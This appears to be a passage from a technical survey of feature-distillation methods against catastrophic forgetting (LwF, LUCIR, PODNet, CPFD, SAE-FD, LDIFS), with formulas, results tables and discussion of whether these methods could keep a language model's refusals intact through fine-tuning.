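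One of the baselines shows why the final layer has to be frozen. It freezes the lower layers instead and trains only that final layer, the classifier. The features of every image then stay the same, so a hidden-state penalty would be zero throughout. Yet retraining a handwritten-digit recognizer on photographed house numbers this way cut its accuracy on handwriting from 99.3% to 67.4%.

### Results on old and new images

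The 2017 paper has three main tests. The first uses MNIST (handwritten digits) as the old domain and SVHN (house numbers) as the new one, with 60,000 training images each. The second splits CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, into 40,000 color images and 10,000 converted to grayscale. The third divides photographs from 50 ImageNet classes by brightness, with 52,503 normal ones as the old domain and 4,445 dark or bright ones as the new.

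The table gives each method's accuracies in percent at its best reported setting, with the old domain first. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) matches outputs on the new images. It normally requires knowing which task an image belongs to, so Jung and colleagues modified it for this problem.

| Method | MNIST / SVHN | Color / gray | Normal / dark and bright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old network, no further training | 99.3 / 31.0 | 77.8 / 64.1 | 85.5 / 76.4 |
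| Fine-tuning, no penalty | 59.9 / 87.8 | 69.4 / 70.8 | 80.1 / 85.7 |
| Fine-tuning the classifier only | 67.4 / 52.0 | 73.9 / 72.0 | 80.2 / 84.4 |
| Plain weight penalty | 80.3 / 86.6 | 72.4 / 74.4 | – |
| EWC | 94.2 / 79.3 | 75.6 / 72.2 | – |
| Modified LwF | 94.8 / 83.8 | 75.9 / 72.8 | 83.9 / 83.2 |
| Less-forgetting learning | 97.4 / 83.8 | 75.8 / 73.7 | 85.0 / 84.4 |

Less-forgetting learning and LwF are easiest to compare when their accuracies on one domain are equal or nearly so. On the digits, both reach 83.8% on the new domain, and less-forgetting learning is 2.6 points more accurate on the old one. On ImageNet, both reach 85.5% on the new domain with weaker penalties, and less-forgetting learning is again 2.6 points ahead on the old one (83.1% against 80.5%). On CIFAR-10, the two are nearly equal on color images, and less-forgetting learning is 0.9 points ahead on gray ones. The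 advantage is consistent but small, and the paper reports only one accuracy per setting, with no spread over repeated runs.

As expected, with a weaker penalty the network forgets more of the old domain and learns the new one better. Cutting $\lambda_e$ from 0.0016 to 0.0002 in the digit experiment lowers accuracy on MNIST, the old domain, from 97.4% to 85.3% and raises it on SVHN, the new one, from 83.8% to 88.6%. Even the weakest setting beats unpenalized fine-tuning on both domains.

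Less-forgetting learning has a smaller advantage over fine-tuning in a longer training sequence. In an experiment that split CIFAR-10 into ten groups of images and trained on one group after another, fine-tuning reached a final accuracy of 67.2% and less-forgetting learning reached 71.1%. Training on all the images together gave 78.2%, so the penalty recovered about a third of the accuracy lost with fine-tuning.

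### Old features, measured on new images

The loss uses only new images, so the method assumes that they activate the same features the old images depend on. If they do, keeping those features stable on house numbers also keeps them stable on handwriting. Jung and colleagues checked this by plotting the features of old training images in two dimensions. After plain fine-tuning, the old and new networks placed these images in different regions. After less-forgetting learning, the two sets of points were well mixed. This is direct, though only visual, evidence that the constraint carried over to the old images.

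The tests were favorable to the assumption, though. A network trained from scratch on SVHN alone had higher average accuracy across both domains than one trained on MNIST alone, which suggests that learning to read house numbers produces most of the features needed for handwritten digits. A network trained only on gray photographs was about as accurate on color ones as on gray ones. Old and new images also share their labels, so with the classifier frozen, the task loss pulls the features of a photographed 3 toward the region where those of handwritten 3s already lie.

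The network's small size also helped. The digit network has 200 features and, going by the layer sizes in the paper, fewer than 300,000 weights. Matching 200 features on 60,000 images imposes 12 million constraints, about forty times the number of weights. In the earlier example of 500 anchor prompts and 7 billion trainable weights, the weights outnumbered the constraints.

*Learning without Forgetting* (Li and Hoiem, 2016), which introduced the rival method of output matching, reports a less favorable test of less-forgetting learning. Li and Hoiem took AlexNet, an early deep image classifier trained on ImageNet, and taught it MNIST, whose handwritten digits have almost nothing in common with photographs of objects. The network's ImageNet score fell from 57.1% to 47.0% after fine-tuning with no penalty, and to 46.9% after less-forgetting learning, so matching features on digits did not help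 preserve the recognition of photographs. Output matching preserved a little more, at 49.8%, but it suffers from the same problem, and Li and Hoiem warn that new images may sample the old domain poorly.

This case is worrying for a developer who wants to preserve refusals. If a customer's data consist of algebra lessons, measuring hidden states only on those lessons may be like measuring ImageNet features on handwritten digits.

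### Learning without Forgetting

In LwF the old and new tasks have different classes. The network keeps its old final layer, gains another for the new classes, and shares everything below. Before training, Li and Hoiem run each new image through the original network and record its probabilities for the old classes. They then train all the layers on the new labels while penalizing departures from the recorded probabilities:

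$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{old}} = -\sum_i q_i^{(0)} \log q_i, \qquad q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

Here $p_i$ is the current probability of old class $i$, and $q_i^{(0)}$ comes from the recorded probabilities by the same formula. The paper uses $T = 2$, which turns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 into 0.75 and 0.25. This gives unlikely classes more influence, partly offsetting the small weight KL gives them. The effect was slight here, and penalizing absolute or squared differences instead gave almost the same accuracies.

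"Learning without Forgetting" compares LwF with less-forgetting learning on seven pairs of tasks, with three runs each. The old tasks were ImageNet and Places365, a set of photographs of scenes. The new ones included bird species, indoor scenes and common objects. Less-forgetting learning did worse on the new task in all seven pairs, by 0.4 to 2.6 points. On the old task it did worse in four pairs, equally well in one and better in two. Settings were chosen by new-task accuracy alone, which may have favored the method with the looser constraint. A further test on two pairs varied the strength of LwF's penalty to compare new-task accuracy at equal old-task accuracy. LwF did better on one pair and about equally well on the other.

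Each group found its own method better after adapting the other's to its own problem. The difference between the problems probably also contributed to the disagreement. Telling apart 200 species of birds requires features that an ImageNet classifier lacks, and a penalty on the features hinders learning them more than output matching does. In domain expansion the classes stay the same, so the network needs fewer new features and the stricter penalty hinders learning less. On this reading, neither result shows that hidden-state matching is better or worse in general.

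The groups agree on weight penalties. Li and Hoiem also tried holding the shared weights near their original values, but LwF did better. Their explanation is that many small weight changes can add up to a large change in the outputs.

### Forgetting between mini-batches

The 2016 paper also claims that networks forget during ordinary training on a single dataset. Networks learn from mini-batches, small groups of examples that each produce one update of the weights. Jung and colleagues picked one mini-batch of 100 images from CIFAR-10's 50,000 and trained a network for 30 passes through the data in a fixed order, so this batch came up once every 500 updates. They measured the loss on it every 50 updates. The loss fell when the network trained on the batch and had risen again by the next measurement, and this pattern repeated every pass.

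In the version of less-forgetting learning for training from scratch, a copy of the current network replaces the reference every 100 updates. The final layer switches between frozen and trainable every 1,000 updates, because keeping it permanently frozen left the training loss too high. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 75.3% to 77.1%. With batch normalization, a common technique for stabilizing training, it rose from 80.1% to 81.0%.

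The oscillation is real, but "forgetting" may be too strong a word for it. An update on a batch lowers the loss partly by fitting peculiarities of those 100 images, and losing that fit matters little. Matching a reference only 100 updates old also slows changes in the features. A lower learning rate might do the same, and the paper does not compare the two. A reference that is repeatedly replaced with a newer copy of the network cannot preserve a disposition over a long run, because each copy includes all the drift so far.

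### LUCIR: matching direction but not length

*Learning a Unified Classifier Incrementally via Rebalancing* (Hou, Pan and colleagues, 2019) adapted the penalty to class-incremental learning, where new classes arrive in phases, as in EFC. Later papers call the method LUCIR. Unlike EFC, it stores a few images from each old class, usually 20, while each new class in CIFAR-100 has 500. This imbalance gives the new classes longer weight vectors in the final layer, so the network assigns too many images to them.

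LUCIR removes length from the calculation. With $w_i$ for the weight vector of class $i$, a bar for division by a vector's own length, and $\kappa$ for a learned scale, the probability of class $i$ is

$$p_i(x) = \frac{\exp\left(\kappa\, \bar{w}_i^\top \bar{f}(x)\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(\kappa\, \bar{w}_j^\top \bar{f}(x)\right)}.$$

Only the angle between the features and each class vector now matters. Hou and colleagues first considered a penalty that keeps the cosines with the old class vectors unchanged. But if the features and class vectors all rotate together, every cosine stays the same and the penalty is zero. They therefore froze the old class vectors and penalized any turn of the features themselves:

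$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dis}}(x) = 1 - \bar{f}(x;\theta_0)^\top \bar{f}(x;\theta).$$

This less-forget constraint equals half the squared distance between the two normalized vectors, so it is the penalty of Jung and colleagues computed on normalized features. If the old features are $(3, 4)$ and the new ones are $(6, 8)$, the original penalty is 12.5 and LUCIR's is zero. If the new ones are $(4, 3)$, the original penalty is 1 and LUCIR's is 0.04. The original penalty is larger for the first change, which leaves every prediction of LUCIR's classifier unchanged, than for the second, which may alter them.

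The penalty's weight is a constant times $\sqrt{|C_n|/|C_o|}$, where $|C_n|$ and $|C_o|$ are the numbers of new and old classes. On CIFAR-100 the constant is 5, so a phase that adds 5 classes to 50 has a weight of about 1.6. A third loss term keeps the stored old images away from the new classes that most resemble them.

Hou and colleagues added these components one at a time on CIFAR-100, training on 50 classes first and the rest in five phases. Each addition raised accuracy, but the step that introduced the less-forget constraint also froze the old class vectors, so the test does not separate their effects. In a simpler run, with all 50 new classes in one phase, the complete method reached 62.3% accuracy, compared with 59.1% for the best version of iCaRL, an earlier method that combines output distillation with stored images. *Memory-Efficient Incremental Learning Through Feature Adaptation*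 (2020) reports that adding normalization and feature distillation to both iCaRL and LwF improves their accuracy.

The choice of inputs for comparing features also matters here. *Class-Incremental Learning using Diffusion Model for Distillation and Replay* (2023) reports LUCIR's accuracy on CIFAR-100, averaged over all phases, as 63.4% with 5 phases, 60.9% with 10 and 57.1% with 25. Using images from a generative model in distillation raised these figures to 64.6%, 63.1% and 62.2%. The gain is largest with 25 phases, where the network has the most opportunity to drift.

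Preserving features also doesn't stop a model from assigning images of old classes to new ones. *A Comprehensive Study of Class Incremental Learning Algorithms for Visual Tasks* (2020) found that distillation reduced confusion among old classes, but that both LwF and LUCIR still erred mainly by mistaking old classes for new ones. It concludes that distillation is not always useful in incremental learning.

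### Why the scheme does not transfer directly to language models

These early methods for matching hidden states relied on two things that a language model lacks. The first is a fixed set of classes that are also the behaviors worth keeping. In a digit classifier, the frozen row of output weights for the digit 3 determines which features make the network answer "3". A trainer can also freeze a language model's unembedding, which has a row for each token in a fixed vocabulary, but no token stands for refusal. A model can refuse with "I can't", "Sorry" or a change of subject, and it can open with "Sure" and then give no help. The boundary between refusing and complying lies somewhere in the layers below the unembedding, and further training changes those layers.

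An image classifier computes a single feature vector, $f(x)$, for each input. Its prediction depends on the image only through $f(x)$, so keeping that vector fixed keeps the prediction fixed. A language model has a final hidden state for every token, so a 50-token prompt has 50 of them, and each token of the reply adds another. The final state at one position determines only the prediction of the next token. Later positions depend on that position through attention, which uses hidden states from earlier layers. Training can therefore change the states that the rest of the reply depends on, even when a penalty on the prompt's last layer is zero. To constrain a reply, the trainer has to run both models on the reply's own tokens or match earlier layers too, as later methods do.

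## Pooled-feature distillation: PODNet and its uses in language models

A penalty on several layers needs a rule for how closely each layer must match the reference. *PODNet* (Douillard, Cord and colleagues, 2020) tested a range of these rules on image classifiers that learn new classes in steps. Comparing sums of the intermediate activations worked much better than comparing every activation separately, and later work applied the idea to language models.

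### Row sums and column sums

A convolutional network passes small filters over an image. Each filter produces one channel, a grid of numbers that records how strongly the filter's pattern appears at each place. A layer's channels together form its feature map. PODNet uses a ResNet, a convolutional network with several stages, and applies a penalty to the feature map at the end of each stage. The reference $\theta_0$ is the network at the end of the previous training step.

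The penalty first squares every activation. It then adds up each row of each channel, which removes the width, and separately adds up each column, which removes the height. The row sums of all channels form one vector $r$, and the column sums form another, $s$. With a bar again for division by a vector's own length, the penalty at one stage is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{spatial}} = \lVert \bar{r}(\theta) - \bar{r}(\theta_0) \rVert_2^2 + \lVert \bar{s}(\theta) - \bar{s}(\theta_0) \rVert_2^2.$$

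The final features $f$ no longer have a width or height, so they get a term of their own, which is LUCIR's penalty apart from a factor of two. The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \sqrt{\frac{n_{\text{seen}}}{n_{\text{new}}}}\left(\frac{\lambda_c}{L-1}\sum_{l=1}^{L-1}\mathcal{L}_{\text{spatial}}^{(l)} + \lambda_f\, \lVert \bar{f}(\theta) - \bar{f}(\theta_0) \rVert_2^2\right),$$

where $L-1$ is the number of feature maps compared, and $n_{\text{seen}}$ and $n_{\text{new}}$ are the numbers of classes seen so far and in the current step. On CIFAR-100, Douillard and colleagues set $\lambda_c = 3$ and $\lambda_f = 1$. If the network already knows 50 classes and learns 50 more one at a time, the square root grows from about 7 to about 10, so the penalty gets stronger as there is more to forget. They credit this factor to LUCIR, although LUCIR's own paper gives the ratio the other way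 up.

A small example shows which changes summing leaves unpenalized. Suppose a single channel is a 2 by 2 grid with 2, 0 in the top row and 0, 2 in the bottom row. After squaring, every row and column adds up to 4, so the row sums and the column sums each normalize to (0.71, 0.71). The table compares the penalty with exact matching, which takes the squared distance between the two normalized maps entry by entry.

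| Change | New top row | New bottom row | Exact matching | Row and column sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both activations double | 4, 0 | 0, 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Both move to the other diagonal | 0, 2 | 2, 0 | 2 | 0 |
| The upper one moves right | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 1 | 0.59 |
| The lower one disappears | 2, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.59 | 1.17 |

Doubling the activations incurs no penalty under either rule because of the normalization. Moving them to the other diagonal incurs no penalty under PODNet's rule because the rows and columns still add up to 4. In a larger grid, the sums stay the same whenever the squared activations rise at two opposite corners of a rectangle and fall by the same amount at the other two. An 8 by 8 channel has 64 activations but only 15 independent row and column sums, so the activations can change in 49 independent directions without penalty. But moving activity from one channel to another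 is penalized because each channel has its own sums.

Global pooling is looser. It sums each channel over the whole grid to one number, so it does not penalize any movement of activation within a channel. Channel pooling sums all the channels at each location, so it penalizes a change in where the network is active but not in which filters are active there.

### From exact matching to global pooling

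Douillard and colleagues compared these rules on CIFAR-100. The network learned 50 classes, then the other 50 one at a time, and kept 20 images of each old class to train on alongside the new ones. Each score is the accuracy over all classes seen so far, averaged over every step. The first number in each pair comes from assigning each image to the class whose stored images' average features are closest to the image's features, and the second comes from the network's classifier.

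| Rule for intermediate layers | With final-feature penalty | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| No matching | 53.3 / 53.0 | 41.6 / 40.8 |
| Exact matching | 49.7 / 52.3 | 42.2 / 40.8 |
| Channel pooling | 57.2 / 54.6 | 55.9 / 50.3 |
| Global pooling | 58.8 / 56.0 | 57.3 / 53.9 |
| Row sums only | 60.9 / 57.5 | 61.3 / 57.5 |
| Column sums only | 60.6 / 57.5 | 61.2 / 57.5 |
| Row and column sums | 61.4 / 58.0 | 61.4 / 57.6 |

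Exact matching interferes with new learning. When Douillard and colleagues added it to the final-feature penalty, accuracy rose by 5 points on the oldest classes and fell by 2 on the newest. Matching row and column sums instead raised accuracy by 7 points on the oldest classes and lowered it by only 0.2 on the newest. Exact matching lowered average accuracy even though the gain on the oldest classes was larger than the loss on the newest, so classes learned in between presumably did worse too.

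The tuning may have made exact matching look worse than it is. Douillard and colleagues say they tuned each alternative on validation data, but a matching weight close to zero would have given roughly the 53.3% that the network reached without intermediate matching. Their search probably did not include weights that small.

Coarse pooling seems to have the opposite fault: it constrains the network too little. Under the nearest-mean method, global pooling scores 2.6 points below row and column sums, and channel pooling scores 4.2 points below. The paper does not report these drops separately for old and new classes, but a looser penalty should not make new classes harder to learn, so the network probably forgot more of the old ones. The kind of information the sums keep also matters, as well as the number of sums. In a layer with more locations than channels, global pooling keeps fewer numbers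 than channel pooling, yet it scores higher here. It seems more important to preserve which filters respond to an image than where they respond.

In the same table, matching intermediate layers works better than matching only the last layer. The final-feature penalty alone reaches 53.3%, while row and column sums alone reach 61.4%, and combining the two brings no further gain by the nearest-mean method. The advantage of intermediate layers does not depend on PODNet's unusual classifier, which represents each class by ten vectors instead of one. With LUCIR's type of classifier, adding row and column sums to the final-feature penalty raised accuracy from 48.0% to 56.7%.

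### Fifty steps of one class

PODNet's advantage over earlier methods grows with the number of steps. In the next table, training again starts from 50 classes of CIFAR-100 with 20 stored images per old class, and results are averaged over three random class orders. BiC matches outputs and corrects the classifier's bias toward new classes. LUCIR and PODNet use the network's own classifier except where stated.

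| Method | 5 steps of 10 classes | 10 steps of 5 | 25 steps of 2 | 50 steps of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | 58.1 | 53.8 | 50.6 | 44.2 |
| BiC | 56.9 | 53.2 | 49.0 | 47.1 |
| LUCIR | 64.0 | 61.2 | 57.6 | 49.3 |
| PODNet | 64.8 | 63.2 | 60.7 | 58.0 |
| PODNet, nearest mean | 64.5 | 64.0 | 62.7 | 61.4 |

PODNet leads LUCIR by less than a point with 5 steps and by 12.1 points with 50. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, its lead with 50 steps is only 5.2 points (62.5% against 57.3%). On the full 1,000 classes, which Douillard and colleagues tested only with 5 and 10 steps, the lead is under 3 points.

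Matching intermediate layers helped most when the network had few stored examples of the old behavior. In the 50-step run on CIFAR-100, PODNet reached 48.4% with only 5 stored images per class, while LUCIR reached 22.2%. With 200 of each class's 500 training images stored, PODNet reached 67.6% and BiC, which matches outputs, reached 67.5%. This suggests that hidden-state matching can partly make up for a small set of anchor prompts, and that a large enough set may make it unnecessary. The analogy assumes that the anchor prompts are samples of the behavior to be kept, as the stored images were.

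PODNet also depends on a good starting point. When the network learned only 10 classes before the one-class steps began, PODNet's lead over LUCIR shrank from 12.1 points to 1.8. A penalty can preserve useful features only if the reference already has them. Aligned language models are closer to having a good starting point, since they have learned a great deal before fine-tuning.

Because PODNet replaces its reference after every step, the stored images and their labels are the only fixed record of the early classes.

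Later image methods loosened the penalty in other ways. *Flashbacks to Harmonize Stability and Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) describes AFC, which uses gradients to give more weight to the features most important to old tasks, an idea similar to Elastic Feature Consolidation. Other methods train a small network to predict the old features from the new ones, so the new features may change as long as the old ones remain recoverable. A rotation of the features would therefore add almost nothing to the penalty.

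### Attention maps and named entities

The language-model studies below measure accuracy on tasks such as labeling names in text, and none tests a disposition such as refusing harmful requests. They can show which kinds of matching help a model keep a skill and how much new learning each kind prevents, but a model could keep every skill they test and still stop refusing such requests.

In *Continual Named Entity Recognition without Catastrophic Forgetting*, Zhang, Cong and colleagues (2023) adapted PODNet's pooling to BERT, an early transformer that reads a whole text at once. Named-entity recognition labels each token as part of a name of some type, such as a hospital or a date, or as no entity. In the continual version, the model learns the types one after another, and the training data at each step label only the current type. A hospital that the model learned to recognize earlier is therefore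 now labeled "no entity". The new data contradict the old behavior, much as a dataset of compliant replies to harmful requests would contradict refusal.

Their method, CPFD, deals with the contradiction by correcting the labels. Wherever the data say "no entity", it uses the old model's prediction instead if that prediction is more confident than the median for its type, and otherwise ignores the token. It also matches the two models' attention weights. In each layer, BERT has 12 attention heads, and head $k$ gives token $i$ a weight $A_{k,i,j}$ for how much it draws on token $j$. Heads take the place of channels here, and the two token positions take the place of width and height. Writing $\Delta$ for the difference between the new and old models, the penalty in one layer is

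$$\sum_{i,j}\Big(\sum_k \Delta A_{k,i,j}\Big)^2 + \sum_{k,j}\Big(\sum_i \Delta A_{k,i,j}\Big)^2 + \sum_{k,i}\Big(\sum_j \Delta A_{k,i,j}\Big)^2.$$

Each term sums the weights along one axis and then compares the sums. The exact version compares every weight separately. A looser version sums the weights over both token positions, leaving one number per head.

Standard attention weights come out of a softmax, so the weights that a token assigns always add up to 1. This makes the third term, and the entire looser version, zero for any pair of models. Yet the looser version did better than no attention matching in the experiments, so the printed equations probably do not exactly describe the code that was run. The code may square the weights first, as PODNet does, or use scores from before the softmax.

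*Exploring Stability-Plasticity Trade-offs for Continual Named Entity Recognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), an extension by some of the same researchers, keeps the penalty and adds weight merging. After each step, its method, SPT, averages the old and new values of the weights that mattered most to the old entity types. If the model knows nine types and has just learned a tenth, SPT merges about 69% of the weights, and the old values count for about 70% of each average.

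Both studies repeated the comparison of pooling rules. The model began with one entity type and learned one more at each step, on medical records (I2B2, 16 types) and on general text (OntoNotes5, 18 types). The scores are micro-averaged F1, which combines the share of names the model labeled that are correct with the share of true names it found, counted over all names together. Each score is averaged over five runs, with a spread of 0.5 to 1.2 points.

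| Attention matching | CPFD, I2B2 | CPFD, OntoNotes5 | SPT, I2B2 | SPT, OntoNotes5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.7 | 60.8 | 70.7 | 63.0 |
| Exact | 71.5 | 63.8 | 74.1 | 66.3 |
| Pooled over one axis at a time | 74.2 | 66.7 | 76.0 | 69.1 |
| Pooled over both positions | 70.2 | 62.3 | 71.9 | 64.6 |

The middle degree of pooling again scores highest, here in all four columns. Unlike in PODNet, exact matching improves on no matching. CPFD's loss also includes a KL penalty on the classifier's outputs. If every row kept that penalty, as seems likely, matching pooled attention added 5 to 6 points over output matching alone. This is some of the better evidence that internal activations carry useful information that outputs on the same text do not. However, the SPT paper's main results list 77.8 on I2B2 for the setting that scores 76.0 in this comparison, and the difference is not explained.

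Correcting the labels helped CPFD more than the attention-matching penalty did. Its score on I2B2 fell by 19 points without the corrected labels and by 5.5 without attention matching. On OntoNotes5, the drops were 7.4 and 5.9 points. When training examples show the opposite of the behavior a developer wants to keep, changing the data may therefore help more than strengthening the penalty.

A direct adaptation of PODNet, which constrains the output of every intermediate layer, did badly on the same problem. In the SPT paper's rerun on I2B2, it scored 18.4 on old entity types and 6.9 on new ones, measured as F1 averaged over types so that rare types count equally. Fine-tuning with no penalty scored 3.2 and 44.6, and CPFD scored 47.0 and 54.9. The adaptation kept a little of the old knowledge but learned almost nothing new. It also used PODNet's unusual classification loss, so the distillation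 penalty may not be the only cause of the low scores.

### Outputs, hidden states and similarities in continued pretraining

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) compared output matching and hidden-state matching more directly in *Lifelong Pretraining*. They continued pretraining RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, on research papers from biomedicine, computer science, materials science and physics, in that order. Pretraining here means predicting words hidden from the model. The model trained for 8,000 steps on biomedicine and 4,000 on each later field, with a memory of 100,000 old examples. The reference was the model after training on the previous field, and the penalties applied to both new text and stored examples.

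Output matching used KL divergence. Hidden-state matching used the squared distance between the last hidden states before the word-prediction layer. A contrastive version compared only how similar the sentences in a batch were to one another, so like CKA it did not penalize rotating all their representations together. After training on the last field, Jin and colleagues fine-tuned each model on two labeled tasks from every field. The table gives the scores for the two earliest fields and the model's loss at predicting masked words in biomedical text, where lower is better.

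| Method | Chemprot (biomedicine) | RCT (biomedicine) | ACL-ARC (computing) | SciERC (computing) | Biomedical word loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 82.1 | 79.6 | 72.7 | 81.4 | 1.654 |
| Replay of old examples only | 82.7 | 80.0 | 72.5 | 81.6 | 1.737 |
| Weight penalty (EWC) | 81.8 | 78.8 | 71.8 | 80.8 | 1.655 |
| Output matching | 83.4 | 81.2 | 73.7 | 81.9 | 1.392 |
| Last hidden state | 82.3 | 79.6 | 71.2 | 78.8 | 1.684 |
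| Similarities between sentences | 82.3 | 79.9 | 71.2 | 80.5 | 1.722 |

Output matching beat hidden-state matching on all four tasks. The differences on RCT and SciERC are clearly larger than the spread between runs, but the difference on ACL-ARC is not. The gap is largest for the word loss, which output matching reduced substantially and hidden-state matching did not reduce at all. This may be because a penalty placed before the prediction layer lets that layer change freely. That does not fully explain the results, because output matching still did better on the labeled tasks, where fine-tuning discards the prediction layer.

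The result is consistent with PODNet and CPFD, which both gained most from intermediate layers, because Jin and colleagues matched only the last hidden state. There, the two penalties differ mainly in how they weight the same drift. KL's weighting seems to have worked better for preserving knowledge of a field, though it might not for preserving a confident refusal.

Output matching also had drawbacks. Physics was the last field the model trained on, and on its Keyphrase task output matching scored 64.8, compared with 67.6 with no protection and 66.0 with hidden-state matching. Jin and colleagues suggest that the penalties made the model too rigid to learn the later fields well. The extra computation also increased the time for 4,000 training steps from about 11 hours to 19.

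In a second experiment, on tweets from 2014 to 2020, the ranking was less clear. When models were fine-tuned on 2016 data and tested on predicting hashtags in 2020, matching similarities scored best with 52.1, followed by output matching with 50.9 and no protection with 49.9. When both fine-tuning and testing used 2020 data, output matching scored 60.5 and matching similarities 59.5. The tweet results do not include plain hidden-state matching. Jin and colleagues conclude that the best kind of distillation depends heavily on the task.

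Fine-tuning before every test also limits what these scores can measure. A model may appear to have kept its knowledge of biomedicine when it has only recovered it from a few labeled examples. Users don't fine-tune a model before sending it a harmful request, so if the model needs fine-tuning to refuse, it has already lost that disposition for practical purposes.

### Sparse features instead of pooled ones

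*SAE-FD*, by a different team (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), reports opposite findings from an earlier language-model method, GeRe. According to the paper, GeRe did better by matching hidden states on stored samples than by matching outputs, but plain L1 or L2 distance was not the best way to compare the hidden states. SAE-FD compares activations after translating them into sparse features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns many directions and rewrites each vector as a combination of a few of them. Ideally, each direction corresponds to one recognizable concept.

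SAE-FD works on the output of the last layer's multilayer perceptron, a vector of 4,096 numbers, which the autoencoder expands into 32,768 features. After each task, the method stores some of the task's inputs together with the activations that the model produces on them. During later tasks it runs the current model on the same inputs, passes both sets of activations through the frozen autoencoder, and computes

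$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FD}} = 1 - \cos\left(g, g^{\text{old}}\right) + \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{k \in \mathcal{A}}\left(g_k - g_k^{\text{old}}\right)^2.$$

Here $g$ contains the feature values before negative values are set to zero, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of features that were active in the stored activations. The first term preserves the overall direction, and the second preserves the strength of each active feature. Unlike PODNet, SAE-FD permanently uses the stored activations from each task as the target, so the reference for an old task does not drift.

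The second term does not constrain inactive features, so that new tasks can use them. The cosine term covers all features, so it still penalizes changes to inactive ones somewhat, although the paper describes them as entirely unconstrained. Exempting inactive features from the second term could be a weakness for safety. If fine-tuning activated a harmful feature on an old prompt, only the cosine term could penalize the change.

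The method adjusts $\lambda$ during training to keep the penalty at a chosen share $\rho$ of the total loss, aiming for

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{FD}}}.$$

With $\rho = 0.2$, the weighted penalty would be a quarter of the task loss. The aim is strong protection early in a new task, when the task loss is high, and weaker protection later. But for a given task loss, the formula also lowers $\lambda$ as the model moves further from the reference, so it penalizes each unit of drift less. Limits on $\lambda$ and gradual updates reduce this effect.

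Zhang, Li and colleagues tested SAE-FD on TRACE, a sequence of eight tasks with 5,000 training examples each. The tasks include judging financial sentiment, completing code and simplifying German text. After the last task, SAE-FD's average score was 52.7%, 2.3 points above the strongest published method in their comparison. Scores on the earlier tasks had fallen by an average of 0.46 points since the model finished training on each one.

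Ning and colleagues also penalize drift feature by feature, but one variant of their method stores no old inputs. It runs the base model and the current model on the new task's data and penalizes drift in the features that the task does not use. A customer would need no anchor prompts, but the method would penalize a change to a feature involved in refusal only if it altered that feature's activity on the customer's own data.

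## LDIFS: feature distance in image-text models and against emergent misalignment

LDIFS, short for "L2 distance in feature space", compares the activations of several layers directly, whereas PODNet first sums them and SAE-FD first translates them into sparse features. Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023) developed it for image-text models in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*. In those models, it preserved old abilities better than a weight penalty did and hardly reduced new learning. Kaczér and colleagues later tried it on a language model as a defense against emergent misalignment, and it had no visible effect.

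### Concept forgetting in CLIP

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, which OpenAI trained together on 400 million captioned images from the web. Training moves each image's vector toward the vector of its own caption and away from those of other captions. The trained model can then classify images without further training, which is called zero-shot classification. For example, given the names of ten kinds of landscape, it encodes each name and picks the one whose vector is most similar to the image's vector.

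CLIP does poorly on specialized material such as satellite photographs, so users often fine-tune the image encoder. Mukhoti and colleagues wanted to know what this does to the model's grasp of everything else. They gave the name "concept forgetting" to any loss of the ability to recognize things outside the new task, and they measured it with a linear probe. A probe is a linear classifier that the experimenter trains on the features of a frozen encoder. If $A_{\text{LP}}(\theta, \mathcal{D})$ is the probe's test accuracy on some other dataset $\mathcal{D}$, the change due to fine-tuning is

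$$\Delta_{\text{LP}}(\mathcal{D}) = A_{\text{LP}}(\theta, \mathcal{D}) - A_{\text{LP}}(\theta_0, \mathcal{D}).$$

A negative value means forgetting. A positive one means that training on the new task also helped with $\mathcal{D}$.

The LDIFS paper favors probe accuracy over zero-shot accuracy because fine-tuning only the image encoder can leave its features mismatched with the text encoder's, even when they still separate the classes well. Probe accuracy is therefore a lenient measure. After ordinary fine-tuning on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, it fell by 3.8 points on average across eight other datasets, while zero-shot accuracy fell by 10.8. Probe accuracy measures what a new classifier could still recover from the features. Zero-shot accuracy is closer to measuring a disposition because it reflects what the model does when asked.

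### From distance in weights to distance in features

Mukhoti and colleagues compared six existing methods, and the two that forgot least were both versions of L2SP. L2SP is a plain weight penalty that pulls weights toward their pretrained values, whereas ordinary weight decay pulls them toward zero. *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks* (2018) proposed it as the standard baseline for fine-tuning image networks. Scaling the penalty by Fisher information, as elastic weight consolidation does, did not improve accuracy on the new task. The paper left open how penalties on the network's function, such as output matching, would compare.

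Mukhoti and colleagues then tracked how far each model moved from the original during training. Under L2SP the encoder first moved away and later came part of the way back, in both its weights and its features. Under the other methods it kept moving away, and those methods forgot more. But two networks with very different weights can compute nearly the same thing, so the authors conjectured that distance between features would be the better quantity to penalize:

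$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LDIFS}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\, \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert \Phi(x_i;\theta) - \Phi(x_i;\theta_0) \rVert_2^2.$$

The images $x_i$ come from the new task, so the method needs no stored data. The vector $\Phi$ combines the activations from five points spread through the encoder. In ViT-B/32, the main model in the experiments, each point gives 50 token vectors of 768 numbers, or 38,400 numbers. LDIFS divides each point's numbers by their joint length, so that every point counts equally, then joins the five sets into one vector of 192,000 numbers. Because each set then has length one, the squared distance cannot exceed 20, whatever the scale of the model's activations.

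The LDIFS experiments used $\lambda = 10$, chosen from values between 0.01 and 100 by accuracy on held-out images from the new task, so the tuning did not select for retaining earlier knowledge.

### Results on ten tasks

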